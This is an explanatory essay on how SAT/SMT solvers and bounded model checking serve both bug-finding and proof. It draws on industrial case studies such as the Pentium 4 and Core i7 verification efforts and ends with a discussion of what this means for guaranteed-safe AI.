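# Verification engines used as bug finders, and what that suggests for guaranteed-safe AI

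## How can one engine both prove a property and find a bug?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that hardware or software behaves as its designers require. A proof covers every possible input, not just those someone thought to test. Such proofs are long and tedious to write by hand, so computer scientists built programs to search for them. A verification engine is a program that tries to decide whether a system can violate a stated property. Researchers built these engines to prove properties, but engineers have also used them heavily to find inputs that make chips and programs fail.

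The system is the circuit or program being checked. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, such as that a program never reads past the end of an array. A counterexample is a concrete input or run that violates the specification. Proving that a system meets its specification means showing that no counterexample exists.

### One query, two answers

The developers of SAGE, a Microsoft tool that looks for security bugs, explained their method with a C function much like this one:

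```
void f(int x) {
    int y = x + 3;
    if (y == 13) abort();
}
```

The call to `abort` stops the program immediately and stands in for any crash. The specification is that `f` never reaches it. Random testing is unlikely to trigger the failure, because the input is a 32-bit integer and exactly one of its 2^32 possible values (about 4.3 billion) leads to the abort. A million random runs would have about a 0.02 percent chance of hitting that value.

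An engine does not need to run the function. It turns the code into a formula with two halves, one for "the system runs" and one for "the property fails":

y = x + 3 **and** y = 13

A solver then looks for values of x and y that make the whole formula true, and returns x = 10, y = 13. This solution reveals a bug, which anyone can confirm by calling `f(10)` and seeing the program stop.

Now change one line of the function, so that y is x + x instead of x + 3. The query keeps its shape:

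y = x + x **and** y = 13

In binary, the last digit of x + x is always 0. This holds even when the sum is too large for 32 bits, because the machine drops digits only from the front. The number 13 is 1101 in binary, so its last digit is 1. No value of x can satisfy both halves of the formula, so the solver reports that it is unsatisfiable. This proves that the function never aborts, since any input that reached the abort would have been a solution.

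A tester could reach the same conclusion about a function this small by running it on all 4.3 billion inputs. A second 32-bit argument would raise the count to 2^64, and testing them all would take about 585 years at a billion runs per second. In the example above, the solver needs only one binary digit of the argument, however many inputs there are.

De Moura and Bjørner (2011), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, describe the same procedure for any conjecture, which is to negate it and give the negation to a solver. If the negation is satisfiable, the values that satisfy it are a counterexample. If it is unsatisfiable, the conjecture is proved. The person who submits the query does not have to choose between looking for a bug and attempting a proof, and often does not know which result will come back.

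A counterexample is easier for an outsider to check than an answer of "unsatisfiable". A counterexample is an input, so anyone who can run the system can test it. "Unsatisfiable" is a claim about every possible input, so the user must either trust the solver or use one of the tools that produce a certificate, a record of the reasoning that a simpler program can check.

### What SAT and SMT solvers take in and give back

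A SAT solver takes a formula whose variables are each true or false, joined by "and", "or" and "not". It returns values that make the formula true, or reports that there are none. A translator puts the function `f` in this form by replacing x and y with 32 true-or-false variables each, one per binary digit, and writing the rules of binary addition as constraints between them. The solver searches by guessing values, working out their consequences and undoing guesses that lead to a contradiction. SAT is NP-complete, so it is intractable in principle, but de Moura and Bjørner report that by 2011 solvers could handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables.

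Encoding a problem entirely in true-or-false variables loses its structure. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver extends SAT to formulas about machine integers, arrays, arithmetic and other data. A "theory" is the set of rules for one kind of data, and a common design pairs a SAT solver with a specialist procedure for each theory. De Moura and Bjørner give the example "a is not at least 3, and a is at least 3 or at least 5". The SAT solver treats "a is at least 3" and "a is at least 5" as unrelated true-or-false variables, and proposes making the first false and the second true. The arithmetic procedure rejects this because no number is below 3 and also at least 5. It returns a new constraint that if a is at least 5, then a is at least 3. With that constraint added, no assignment works, so the original formula is unsatisfiable.

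Whether a solver proves a property or finds a bug can depend on the theory it uses. Binary search, a standard way to look up a value in a sorted array, repeatedly computes the midpoint between two positions by adding them and halving the sum. A solver with a theory of mathematical integers will prove that the midpoint of two valid positions is always a valid position. But a signed 32-bit machine integer cannot exceed 2^31 − 1. If both positions are 2^30, their sum is 2^31, which overflows to −2^31, and the program looks for an array element at a negative position. A solver with a theory of fixed-width machine integers finds this counterexample. At Microsoft, a program-analysis tool connected to the SMT solver Z3 found several overflow bugs of this kind in the company's code.

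A solver may also find neither a proof nor a bug. It can run out of time or memory, and for some theories no program can decide every formula.

### Soundness

A sound verifier never reports a property as proved when it is false. Soundness restricts only the "unsatisfiable" answers, so a sound verifier may still raise false alarms, and many do so by design. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, explain that engineers usually model a system's environment as allowing more behavior than can really occur. If the system is safe in that model, it is also safe in reality, but the verifier may report spurious counterexamples, which are violations that exist in the model of a system but not in the system itself. These are usually tolerable for a device driver, but for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, the three researchers expect so many that verification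 becomes useless.

Verifiers are programs too, and they have bugs. Lean is a widely used system in which people and AI models write proofs that a small core program, the kernel, checks step by step. In July 2026 Lean's developers repaired two soundness bugs in the kernel within a week. Either one allowed a malicious program to get a proof of "False" accepted, and every other statement follows from "False". Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). An independent proof checker did not have the other bug, but an attacker could exploit a separate flaw in that checker at the same time, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). An honest user would be unlikely to trigger these bugs by accident, but they show that trusting a proof also means trusting the software that checked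 it. The input x = 10 requires much less trust, because a reader can run the program on it and see whether it stops.

### What a proof covers

Even a sound verifier proves something only about its inputs, which Seshia and colleagues list as a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property. If any of these does not match reality, the system can still have a bug that the proof does not rule out.

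In the binary search above, the gap was between the model's mathematical integers and the machine's integers. A similar gap appeared in Lean, between a function's logical definition and its compiled code. The security company Trail of Bits (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, described a Lean function that extracts part of a string. When the starting position was extremely large, the logical definition returned an empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire original string. The company used the conflicting results to derive a contradiction, and from that a few-line "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's kernel was not at fault. The trick works only in proofs that rely on the output of compiled code as evidence, and Lean lists that dependence when a user asks what a proof assumes.

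One test of how much such gaps matter in practice came out rather well for proof. AI agents had written lean-zip, a library that compresses and decompresses files, along with Lean proofs that decompression exactly undoes compression. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how an AI agent then put the library through more than 105 million test runs. The runs exposed no memory errors in the verified code, but they did expose two bugs outside it, one in a part of the library that nobody had verified and one in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on.

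The written specification can also fall short of what its author meant. In *How Verified is My Code?* (2015), Groce, Ahmed and colleagues took a sorting routine from the first results of a web search and checked it with CBMC, a bounded model checker for C programs. A bounded model checker uses a solver to determine whether a system can violate a property within a fixed number of steps. CBMC found a bug, a read outside the array. They fixed it and ran CBMC again on all arrays of up to two elements, and it reported "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL" in less than a second.

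To find out how much this success showed, the researchers generated 81 altered versions of the routine, each with one small change, and ran the same check on them. With arrays of up to two elements, 26 altered versions still passed. With three elements, 8 did. Some of those changes were harmless, but one had removed half of a swap, so the routine copied one element over another. Given three numbers, it returned an ordered array in which the largest number appeared twice and the smallest was missing. This version passed because the specification required the output to be in order but not to contain the same numbers as the input. Once the researchers added that requirement, CBMC caught the faulty version with three-element arrays.

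In the experiment, the 18 altered versions that passed at size two and failed at size three contained faults that no array of two elements could reveal. Raising the bound can expose such faults, but computing time grows quickly. With the original specification, the step from three elements to four took nearly nine hours. An "unsatisfiable" result from a bounded check therefore means that no failure exists up to that size or number of steps. It becomes a proof for all sizes only if someone also shows that the bound is large enough, and Groce and colleagues call choosing a bound for real C programs more an art than a science.

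Better engines do not close the gap in the specification. Nora Ammann, who directs a verification program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, expects in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that as automated proof search grows, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to inspect.

### The claims at issue

The same query can prove a property or find a bug, so the technology itself does not determine which use is more valuable. A common view is that verification engines have been useful mainly for finding bugs, and that proofs have been a rarer and smaller benefit. Alastair Reid's account of his own team's work, *Finding Bugs versus Proving Absence of Bugs* (2016), fits this view. The team used a model checker on Arm processors, checking only up to a limited number of clock cycles, and accepted that this could not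 prove the absence of bugs. They looked for bugs first because it makes little sense to try to prove a design correct while it still has bugs.

One team's priorities do not settle the matter, and effort spent on proofs is hard to separate from effort spent on finding bugs. Work on verifying the sorting routine exposed a real bug before the proof was complete, so it counts as both. The fair test of a proof's value is whether someone acted on it, by dropping tests they would otherwise have run or shipping a design they would otherwise have held back.

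The other claim is a forecast that the tools of guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI), too, would be useful mainly for exposing failures. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes GS AI as a family of methods for giving an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. A verifier would supply the guarantee by showing that the system meets a safety specification relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.

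If the forecast is right, GS AI would still be useful, but it would fall short of its purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed it because people who search for failures can miss serious ones, and they want assurance that does not depend on whether a search happens to find them. A difference from ordinary software also bears on the forecast. Anyone can confirm the counterexample x = 10 by running the function, but a counterexample from a world model might be a sequence of actions that ends in harm to people, which nobody can confirm by trying it out.

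## How did SAT solvers turn model checking into bug hunting?

Model checking automatically decides whether a system with finitely many states can violate a specification. A circuit's state is the combination of values in its latches, which each store one bit. The first model checkers, in the early 1980s, visited the reachable states one at a time. A circuit with n latches can have 2^n states, and *Bounded Model Checking Using Satisfiability Solving* puts the practical limit of this approach at under a million states, or around twenty latches.

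### Why decision diagrams ran out of memory

Around 1990, several research groups found ways to process whole sets of states at once. A true-or-false formula can describe such a set compactly. In a circuit with latches a, b and c, the formula "a and b" describes the two states in which a and b are 1 and c is either 0 or 1. Model checkers stored these formulas as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), graphs that compress a formula's truth table by storing repeated parts only once. For a given order of the variables, each set has exactly one BDD, so a program can easily tell whether two sets are the same.

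A BDD-based checker starts with the set of initial states and repeatedly adds every state the circuit can reach in one more step. If the set includes a state that violates the property, the checker has found a bug. If a round adds nothing, the set contains every reachable state, and the checker has proved the property for runs of any length. *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003), a survey of the field, reports that this method extended model checking to systems with 10^20 states and more, and that companies such as Intel and IBM began to build their own checkers.

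The weak point of BDDs was their size, which depends heavily on the order of the variables. For example, a BDD that checks whether two ten-bit numbers are equal has 32 nodes if the order alternates between the bits of the two numbers. If all the bits of one number come first, it has 3,071 nodes, because it must distinguish every value that number could take. Some formulas have no order that keeps the BDD small. For the rest, Clarke and colleagues note that every known algorithm for finding a good order takes exponential time, so engineers relied on rules of thumb and their own knowledge of the design.

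### Limiting the number of steps

Biere and Kröning recall in *SAT Based Model Checking* that by 1997 the capacity of BDDs had stalled, as had interest in them. Edmund Clarke hired Armin Biere and Yunshan Zhu at Carnegie Mellon University to try SAT solvers instead. They struggled for ten months to replace or improve on BDDs. Then Alessandro Cimatti came to Pittsburgh for an AI conference, and over lunch the group realized that researchers in AI planning did not care about completeness, the guarantee of an answer in every case. A model checker could look for a bug within a limited number of steps, just as a planner could look for a plan of limited length.

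In 1999, Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, introduced bounded model checking (BMC). For a property P that should hold in every state, the formula is:

I(s₀) **and** T(s₀, s₁) **and** … **and** T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) **and** (not P(s₀) **or** … **or** not P(sₖ))

Each s is a copy of the circuit's variables at one moment in the run. I describes the initial states, and T describes the steps the circuit can take. The formula contains k copies of T, followed by the condition that the property P fails at some point. A solution is a run of at most k steps that violates P. Users normally start with a small k and increase it, so the first counterexample they find is as short as possible, which makes it easier to understand.

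A two-bit counter makes a good example. It starts at 00 and must never reach 11. Call the low bit a and the high bit b. At each step the counter flips a, and it flips b if a was 1:

```
k = 2:   00 -> 01 -> 10          formula unsatisfiable
k = 3:   00 -> 01 -> 10 -> 11    formula satisfiable
```

At k = 2 the solver finds nothing, although the counter is faulty. At k = 3 it returns the failing run.

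Suppose an engineer repairs the counter so that it returns from 10 to 00. The formula is then unsatisfiable at every k. Each result rules out failures only within the bound checked, no matter how far the engineer raises it.

The 1999 paper stated the priority behind this trade: "Finding counterexamples is arguably the most important feature of model checking." Yet one of its most striking results was a proof that a 16-bit multiplier, which computes its result over several steps, always agreed with a second multiplier of a different design. Multipliers are notoriously hard for BDDs. Even with variables ordered by hand, the standard version of the BDD-based checker SMV took 12 hours on the seventh output bit and more than 17 hours on the eighth. An improved version exceeded a gigabyte of memory on the ninth. The fastest SAT-based run covered all sixteen bits in 18 minutes, using at most 5 megabytes.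 The SAT-based checks were full proofs because each output bit needs only a known, small number of steps.

The researchers also tested a circuit that shares a resource among several users. When they removed some timing assumptions that the design depended on, SAT solvers found a counterexample within about a second, even with 15 users, while the improved SMV took 24 minutes. For the correct design, the SAT solvers could show only that no counterexample of length 5 or 10 existed.

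### How the solver searches

BMC depends on a solver that can handle the very large formulas it produces. Modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which records the reason for each dead end as a new constraint. They take a formula as a list of clauses. A clause joins variables or their negations with "or", and a solution must satisfy every clause. Consider these four:

```
1.  not a or b
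2.  not a or c
3.  not b or not c or d
4.  not b or not d
```

Suppose the solver guesses that a is true. Clause 1 can now hold only if b is true, and clause 2 only if c is true. Filling in forced values like this is called unit propagation. With b and c both true, clause 3 forces d to be true but clause 4 forces it to be false, which is a conflict.

A CDCL solver traces the conflict back to its cause before undoing its guess, while a simpler solver would just undo the guess and try a = false. Clauses 3 and 4 mean that b and c cannot both be true, because d would have to be both true and false. Clauses 1 and 2 make b and c true whenever a is true. So a can never be true, and the solver adds the learned clause "not a" to its list.

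The learned clause also determines how far back the solver goes. Suppose it had guessed values for two unrelated variables, e and f, before it reached a. Neither played a part in the conflict, so the solver jumps back past both guesses (a backjump) and permanently sets a to false. Without the learned clause, the solver might guess a = true again each time it changed e or f, and repeat the same work. In this example, setting b to false satisfies the remaining clauses, so the formula has a solution. When a conflict occurs with no guesses left to undo, the formula is unsatisfiable.

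*GRASP* (Marques Silva and Sakallah, 1996) combined conflict analysis, learned clauses and backjumping in one SAT solver. Many of its test problems came from automatic test generation, where engineers compute inputs that expose manufacturing faults in chips.

Five years later, *Chaff* (Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues, 2001) kept much the same conflict analysis and concentrated on speed. On most problems, solvers spent more than 90 percent of their time on unit propagation, largely because they kept revisiting clauses that could not yet force anything. A clause with ten entries forces a value only when nine of them are false. Chaff therefore watches just two entries that are not false in each clause, and ignores the clause until one of them becomes false. It then looks for another entry to watch, and if there is none, the other watched entry must be true. The solver need not update these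 watches when it backtracks, which makes undoing guesses very fast.

Chaff also changed how the solver chooses its next guess. It keeps a score for each pairing of a variable with one of its two possible values, and raises the score whenever a new learned clause contains that pairing. It periodically divides all the scores by a constant, so old conflicts count for less. The solver guesses the pairing with the highest score, which keeps the search focused on variables involved in recent conflicts. Moskewicz and colleagues credit this rule with a tenfold improvement on their hardest problems.

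"Chaff: Engineering an Efficient SAT Solver" reports that Chaff was generally 10 to 100 times faster than other public solvers on difficult problems from chip design. Chaff solved all 100 problems in one set of satisfiable problems from microprocessor verification in under eight minutes total. The team stopped the comparison after SATO, a rival solver, gave up on 32 of the first 41.

### Did bounded model checking drive solver progress?

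The evidence doesn't show that demand from BMC alone produced better solvers. GRASP came out three years before the 1999 paper, and its authors had chip testing in mind. Chaff's reported gains were on general benchmarks and a different style of processor verification. Some industrial demand also predated the 1999 paper, since Siemens had adopted SAT solvers for checking circuits over limited time intervals by 1997.

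The 2003 survey provides clearer evidence that progress in solvers helped BMC. It compares solvers on 13 IBM hardware designs with known bugs. GRASP found the bug in 8 of them with its usual settings, and in 10 after Ofer Strichman tuned it for BMC formulas. Chaff found all 13 with no special tuning, although the tuned GRASP was faster on three of the hardest.

BMC also contributed to SAT solving. Strichman exploited the repetitive structure of BMC formulas, and other researchers built solvers that keep their learned clauses when the user raises the bound, so the search does not restart from scratch. Biere and Kröning also say that BMC encouraged investment in SAT research, which is plausible, though Biere was one of BMC's inventors. The evidence better fits the broader claim that chip design as a whole created the demand for SAT solvers and BMC became one of their most important uses.

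Researchers disagree about how much solvers have improved since then. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023) describes continuous progress since a breakthrough around 2000. Sakallah and Marques Silva, who created GRASP, have argued that there has been no major performance breakthrough in almost two decades. *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) rejects their view. As evidence, Biere has shown results for leading solvers from the 1990s to 2022, all run on the problems from the 2022 SAT competition. Recent versions of the Kissat solver performed best, and GRASP came last. Solvers could have made steady gains of this kind without another leap like Chaff's.

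### What happened on industrial designs

The early comparisons tested SAT-based searches of limited length against BDD-based searches of unlimited length, so the SAT solvers might have done better only because they had less to do. They also often compared tuned SAT solvers with BDD tools that no expert had tuned.

Copty, Fix and colleagues at Intel tried to make the comparison between SAT-based and BDD-based checking fairer in *Benefits of Bounded Model Checking at an Industrial Setting* (2001). They built a SAT-based checker, Thunder, and adapted Intel's BDD-based checker, Forecast, so it could also run with a bound. Of their 17 test circuits, two had no bug and 15 had bugs that Forecast had already found under some setting. If anything, this selection favored Forecast.

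With both tools on default settings, Thunder was much faster. On one circuit it took 2 seconds and Forecast took 1 hour 43 minutes. When experts chose the best configuration and variable order for Forecast on each circuit, Thunder, still on its default settings, was faster on eight circuits and Forecast was faster on nine. Thunder failed to finish three of those nine, including both of the circuits without a bug.

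So the solver roughly matched BDDs in speed and saved the expert's time. Copty and colleagues could not measure how much time it saved, because nobody had recorded the hours spent tuning Forecast. They also removed the instructions that engineers had written to shrink the designs by hand. Thunder still handled most of these larger versions, one of which produced a formula with 121,786 variables. The researchers considered the larger versions far beyond Forecast's reach and reported no Forecast runs on them. However, the bounds in these tests were only 4 to 11 steps.

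At Compaq, Bjesse, Leonard and Mokkedem found longer failures in part of the memory system of a new Alpha processor (*Finding Bugs in an Alpha Microprocessor Using Satisfiability Solvers*, 2001). They studied the merge buffer, which combines writes to the same address to reduce traffic to memory. Engineers had already tested it extensively by simulation. It had about 14,400 latches, which the team cut to about 600 for most properties. Some of their simplifications were formally incorrect, which they accepted because they wanted to find bugs, not prove there were none. If the checker found no failure in the simplified design, that result had "little meaning".

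They summarize the improvement as a fall from days to minutes. The individual runs show how much it depended on the length of the failure:

| Length of failing run | SMV (BDDs) | BMC (SAT) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 17.3 hours | 85 seconds |
| 38 steps | 5.2 hours | 39 seconds |
| 76 steps | 7.5 hours | 10 minutes |
| 144 steps | 12.4 hours | 3 hours |

BMC was more than 700 times faster on the shortest failure and about four times faster on the longest, even though it ran on a slower computer (a 450 MHz PC against a 700 MHz Alpha machine). The results also depended on the solver. These times are for a commercial solver, while GRASP hit its time limit of 10,000 seconds on three of the eight failures in the full comparison.

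The merge buffer relies on neighboring components to send it only certain inputs, so Bjesse and colleagues had to write small models of those neighbors to rule out spurious counterexamples. They point out that an earlier BMC study of PowerPC chips skipped this step. That study found short counterexamples quickly, but they were false alarms caused by illegal inputs.

*Experimental Analysis of Different Techniques for Bounded Model Checking* (2003), by Amla, Kurshan and colleagues, is the broadest of these comparisons and reports the same decline with depth. It covers 62 problems, mostly hardware designs from customers of the design-software company Cadence. Each method ran with default settings after the same automatic simplifications. SAT beat BDDs on 19 of the 20 problems whose shortest counterexample had at most 30 steps, and on all seven with counterexamples of 34 to 60 steps. Beyond 60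 steps, BDDs did better. They found one counterexample of 1,152 steps in 49 seconds, while the better of the two SAT solvers took 17 minutes. On another, of 801 steps, BDDs took 75 seconds and both SAT solvers ran out of memory.

This comparison has a selection effect. The researchers knew the lengths of most of these counterexamples because a BDD-based checker had already found them, so the sample was unlikely to include deep bugs that defeat BDDs. The Alpha results show that SAT can do better in such cases. Still, the formula needs another copy of the circuit for every step, so it is not surprising that SAT does worse relative to BDDs as runs get longer.

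Amla and colleagues also included a much cruder method that tried randomly chosen runs of the design. It was faster than both BDDs and SAT on eight of the 16 shallow problems where a single bad state would count as a failure. For shallow bugs, then, the solver's advantage over random search was mostly that it was more consistent.

By 2003, companies commonly used both BMC and BDD engines. According to Biere and colleagues' survey, some teams ran the two in parallel and stopped when either finished, while others used BMC first to find the shallow bugs and turned to BDDs for a proof once BMC became too slow.

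### Getting proofs back from the same solvers

BMC gives up completeness, although a large enough bound restores it in principle. The repaired counter visits only 00, 01 and 10, all within two steps, so a search to k = 2 covers every reachable state. The smallest bound that settles a property this way is its completeness threshold. For a 32-bit counter, reaching every state takes over four billion steps. The threshold is also hard to calculate in general, and easier estimates can be far too high. If a system can move from any state to any other in one step, the true threshold is 1, but an estimate based on the longest run without a repeated state is close to the total number of states.

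Induction can prove a property without searching the whole system. In the repaired counter, the new low bit is 1 only if both old bits were 0, and the new high bit is 1 only if the old low bit was 1. Using a single copy of T, the solver can check whether any step goes from a permitted state to 11. Such a step would need the old low bit to be both 0 and 1, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Since the counter starts at 00 and no step leads to 11, it never reaches 11.

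One-step induction often fails on correct designs because the solver may start from a state that the system can never reach. For example, a circuit that alternates between 00 and 01 never enters 10, but if it did, it would then move to 11. If the property being checked is that the circuit never enters 11, the solver will report the step from 10 to 11, which is a spurious counterexample.

k-induction deals with this by requiring several permitted states in a row before the violation. With two, the solver needs a state that leads to 10, and there is none. Together with an ordinary BMC check of the first few steps, this proves the property. If the circuit could also stay in 10, the solver could lengthen the false run forever by repeating that state. Mary Sheeran, Satnam Singh and Gunnar Stålmarck closed this gap in 2000 by requiring all the states in the run to be different. k-induction can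 then settle every such property of a finite system in principle, though the necessary k may be too large in practice.

Often a better solution is to find a stronger property that is easier to prove. In this circuit, "the high bit is always 0" rules out both 10 and 11, and one-step induction proves it. People used to find such properties, called inductive invariants, mostly by hand, but two later methods use the solver to find them.

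Interpolation, which Kenneth McMillan introduced to model checking in 2003, makes use of failed bug searches. When a BMC formula is unsatisfiable, an algorithm can extract from the solver's reasoning a formula describing a set of states that cannot lead to a violation within the bound. The set includes every state reachable in one step, and usually some unreachable states too. The checker adds the set to the initial states and repeats the search. If a round adds no new states, the checker has an inductive invariant and therefore a proof. If the enlarged set leads to a violation, the counterexample may be spurious, so the checker starts again with a larger k.

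IC3, which Aaron Bradley published in 2011, keeps formulas from growing with the length of the run by using only one copy of T in each query. It looks for a state that is one step from a violation, such as 10 in the circuit above, and uses the solver to check whether the system could have reached that state from any state not yet ruled out. If not, IC3 adds a clause that excludes the state, and tries to make the same clause exclude many similar ones. In this circuit, the clause could be that the high bit is 0. If IC3 can instead trace the steps back to an initial state, it has found a real bug.

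Both methods rely on the same CDCL solvers that made BMC fast, so better solvers eventually helped with proofs too. Bug finding benefited first because a bounded search needs only the design and the property, while a proof also needs an invariant.

### From circuits to C programs

The same approach works for software. CBMC, the checker from the sorting example, turns a C program into a formula by copying the body of each loop a fixed number of times. It can also add an unwinding assertion, which checks that no run of the program needs more passes through the loop than that. If this check and all the others succeed, the result covers every run. Suppose a loop adds 1 to x, starting from 0, until x reaches 100, and the program then asserts that x is greater than 50. With ten copies of the loop body, the unwinding assertion fails, which shows that the search was incomplete. With 100 copies, both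 assertions succeed, which proves that x is always greater than 50 when the loop ends.

K-induction can help with the many programs whose loops have no practical limit on iterations. The checker gives the loop's variables arbitrary values and tries to prove the property from there. But this discards most of what the program guarantees about those variables, so the proof often fails for correct programs.

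Menezes, Manino and colleagues tried to restore some of that information in *Interval Analysis in Industrial-Scale BMC Software Verifiers* (2024). They worked with ESBMC, a checker that translates programs into the same intermediate language as CBMC and computes a range of possible values for each variable before calling the solver. In the loop above, x must be exactly 100 when the loop ends, so the checker can prove the assertion without copying the loop. On 9,537 C programs from a software verification competition and on power-management firmware for Intel processors, the ranges were essential for solving 203 cases.

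Menezes and colleagues credit Amazon Web Services and Arm with popularizing BMC for software. They report that developers use these tools to find bugs, and that ESBMC found one in the specification of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The tools can also prove programs safe, but even with k-induction and modern solvers, they still can't do so for many real programs.

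## Do chip makers use formal tools for bugs or for sign-off?

Chip makers use formal tools for both, sometimes on different parts of the same chip. But they do most of their checking by simulation, which means running a software model of the chip on test inputs. Simulation is very slow. Bentley reports in *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor* that Intel's computers had simulated about 238 billion clock cycles of the Pentium 4 by December 1999, when the company sent the design to the factory (a step called tape-out). A finished 1 GHz chip runs that many cycles in about four minutes.

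Engineers who use formal tools for bug hunting write properties for the parts of a design that worry them, run a bounded check on each property, and fix the bugs it finds. They can start before the design is complete and take shortcuts like the Alpha team's formally incorrect simplifications. Arm's Alastair Reid gives the stopping rule in *Finding Bugs versus Proving Absence of Bugs*: "you are done when the bug curve flattens off." A flat curve means only that the method has stopped finding bugs. There may be few left, or the rest may lie beyond the bound or violate properties that nobody wrote down.

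Formal sign-off means accepting a hardware block as finished based on proofs instead of simulation coverage. The team must specify everything the block should do, fully prove that it meets each part of that specification, and check every assumption about neighboring blocks that the proofs rely on. This takes specialists and often years of work. A manager can then conclude that the block meets its specification on every input those assumptions allow, and can stop paying for most of the simulation.

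Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues at Intel explain in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* why it is hard to move gradually from finding bugs with formal tools to relying on them for sign-off. In coverage-driven testing, engineers list every interesting situation they can think of and run random tests until they have hit most of them, hoping the same tests will also hit situations they did not think of. If someone proves that the chip handles half of the list correctly, the engineers still need the random tests for everything that is not on the list, so a partial proof saves very little simulation.

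### Ten thousand proofs for the Pentium 4

A costly bug gave Intel a reason to take proof seriously. In 1994 its Pentium processor turned out to give wrong answers to some divisions. The flaw, known as FDIV after the division instruction, led to a recall, and in January 1995 Intel announced a $475 million charge against earnings. *Chips with Confidence* (O'Leary, 2016) cites a 2003 estimate that a similar mistake would have cost $12 billion in 2003.

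The Pentium 4 was the first Intel project to use formal verification on a large scale. The tools were far from able to handle the whole chip, so the engineers chose the floating-point units, which do arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts, and the logic that decodes instructions. Bugs in both areas had made it into earlier chips. By tape-out the team had over 10,000 proofs, most of which compared part of the design with a separately written specification, and had to keep them all working as the design changed.

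The proofs found over 100 of the 7,855 logic bugs that Intel recorded before tape-out, a little more than 1 percent. Simulation found 5,809, and engineers reading the code found 1,554. However, Bentley believes that every other check before manufacture would have missed about 20 of the bugs that the proofs found.

One of the 20 bugs was in the multiplication instruction, FMUL. When the chip was set to round up, it could mishandle the bit that helps decide whether rounding is needed. The bug required both numbers, written in binary, to end in at least 14 zeros, then a 1, then some more zeros, with the trailing zeros of the two numbers adding up to exactly 54. Bentley puts the odds of this at about 1 in 5 × 10^20 for random numbers. Even a finished chip trying a billion random multiplications a second would need about 16,000 years, on average, to hit the bug. But numbers that end in many zeros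 are common in practice, so a customer might have found it much sooner.

The figure of 20 is a judgment, since nobody reran the project without the proofs. Schubert's *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors* gives a similar count of 18 critical bugs, and senior experts on the project classed some of them as likely to have escaped.

The total is low partly because simulation came first and quickly caught most of the bugs. The team then used proofs to make sure that no rare case remained. Schubert, who also worked at Intel, writes that the program's main aim was "to prove design correctness rather than hunt for bugs". So a better measure of the program is how many bugs it left behind. Schubert reported in 2003 that nobody had found a design error in any area the team had formally verified.

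Even so, Intel planned the proofs as an addition to simulation and did not cut any simulation because of them, so they did not serve as formal sign-off. The proofs also took a lot of work. Proving one property of the memory execution unit took about 12 person-quarters, or three years of one engineer's time. With a newer tool, the team adapted the proof to a successor chip in 5 person-quarters and to another in 1.5.

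### Replacing tests on the Core i7

The strongest case for proof is the execution cluster of the Core i7, which Kaivola and colleagues described in 2009. A cluster is a major component of a processor core. This one does the computations for more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small internal operations into which a processor breaks its instructions. Intel kept the basic early tests and a moderate amount of stress testing, but dropped coverage-driven testing and relied on proofs instead.

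The work took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people on it at any time, about the size of a normal testing team for a cluster or slightly larger. Rerunning the proofs took a fraction of the computing that simulation would have used.

The main engine was a symbolic simulator built on BDDs, not a bounded model checker. An ordinary simulator puts a 0 or a 1 on each wire, but a symbolic simulator can put a variable there instead. If the inputs to an "and" gate are a and b, its output is the formula "a and b". At the end of the run, the tool compares the formulas on the output wires with the specification. One such run can cover all 2^160 combinations of two 80-bit numbers. For harder operations such as division, the engineers had to break the proof into steps. They also wrote an inductive invariant with about 800 parts, many of them needed only because the chip saves power by stopping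 the clocks of idle circuits.

Every proof relied on assumptions about what the other clusters would send. The team automatically turned these assumptions into checks that ran during full-chip simulations, and corrected many of the assumptions as a result.

Three bugs escaped into manufactured chips, the fewest of any cluster:

- A floating-point store could signal an event incorrectly when it received the value negative infinity directly from another unit. The specification had treated that signal as "don't care", so the proof accepted any value.
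- When two threads broadcast a setting at the same moment, the core could store one thread's value for both. The team had not yet verified this piece of logic at tape-out.
- Certain memory accesses raised the wrong kind of fault. The cluster correctly followed its protocol for working with the memory cluster, but the protocol itself was wrong.

Full-chip simulation caught two more bugs that the formal team had missed. In one, the design and the specification had inherited the same outdated behavior from an earlier project. The other was in logic that the team had not finished verifying. Of the five missed bugs, three were due to a wrong or incomplete specification, two to unfinished work, and none to an engine wrongly reporting a proof.

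The comparison with other clusters was not a controlled experiment. Arithmetic has unusually clear specifications, and the memory cluster had been the largest source of hardware bugs on the Pentium 4, so the execution cluster might have had the fewest escaped bugs anyway. Intel's later practice is better evidence. *Formal Hardware Verification* (Seger, 2015) lists proof as the primary check on this cluster before manufacture, covering more than 3,000 microinstructions. By 2021 a typical design had more than 5,000, and *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Bar Kama and Kaivola, 2021) describes full formal verification of execution engines as standard practice in virtually all Intel Core projects of the previous two decades. Intel is unlikely to have continued doing so much proof if it did not find the results useful.

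Bar Kama and Kaivola also used the proof tools to look for security bugs. Because every variable in a symbolic simulation has a name, they could see which data each result depended on. They found several previously unknown leaks, in which an operation wrote out data left by an earlier one. The leaks were in results that the specification had left undefined, much like the "don't care" signal behind the first Core i7 escape.

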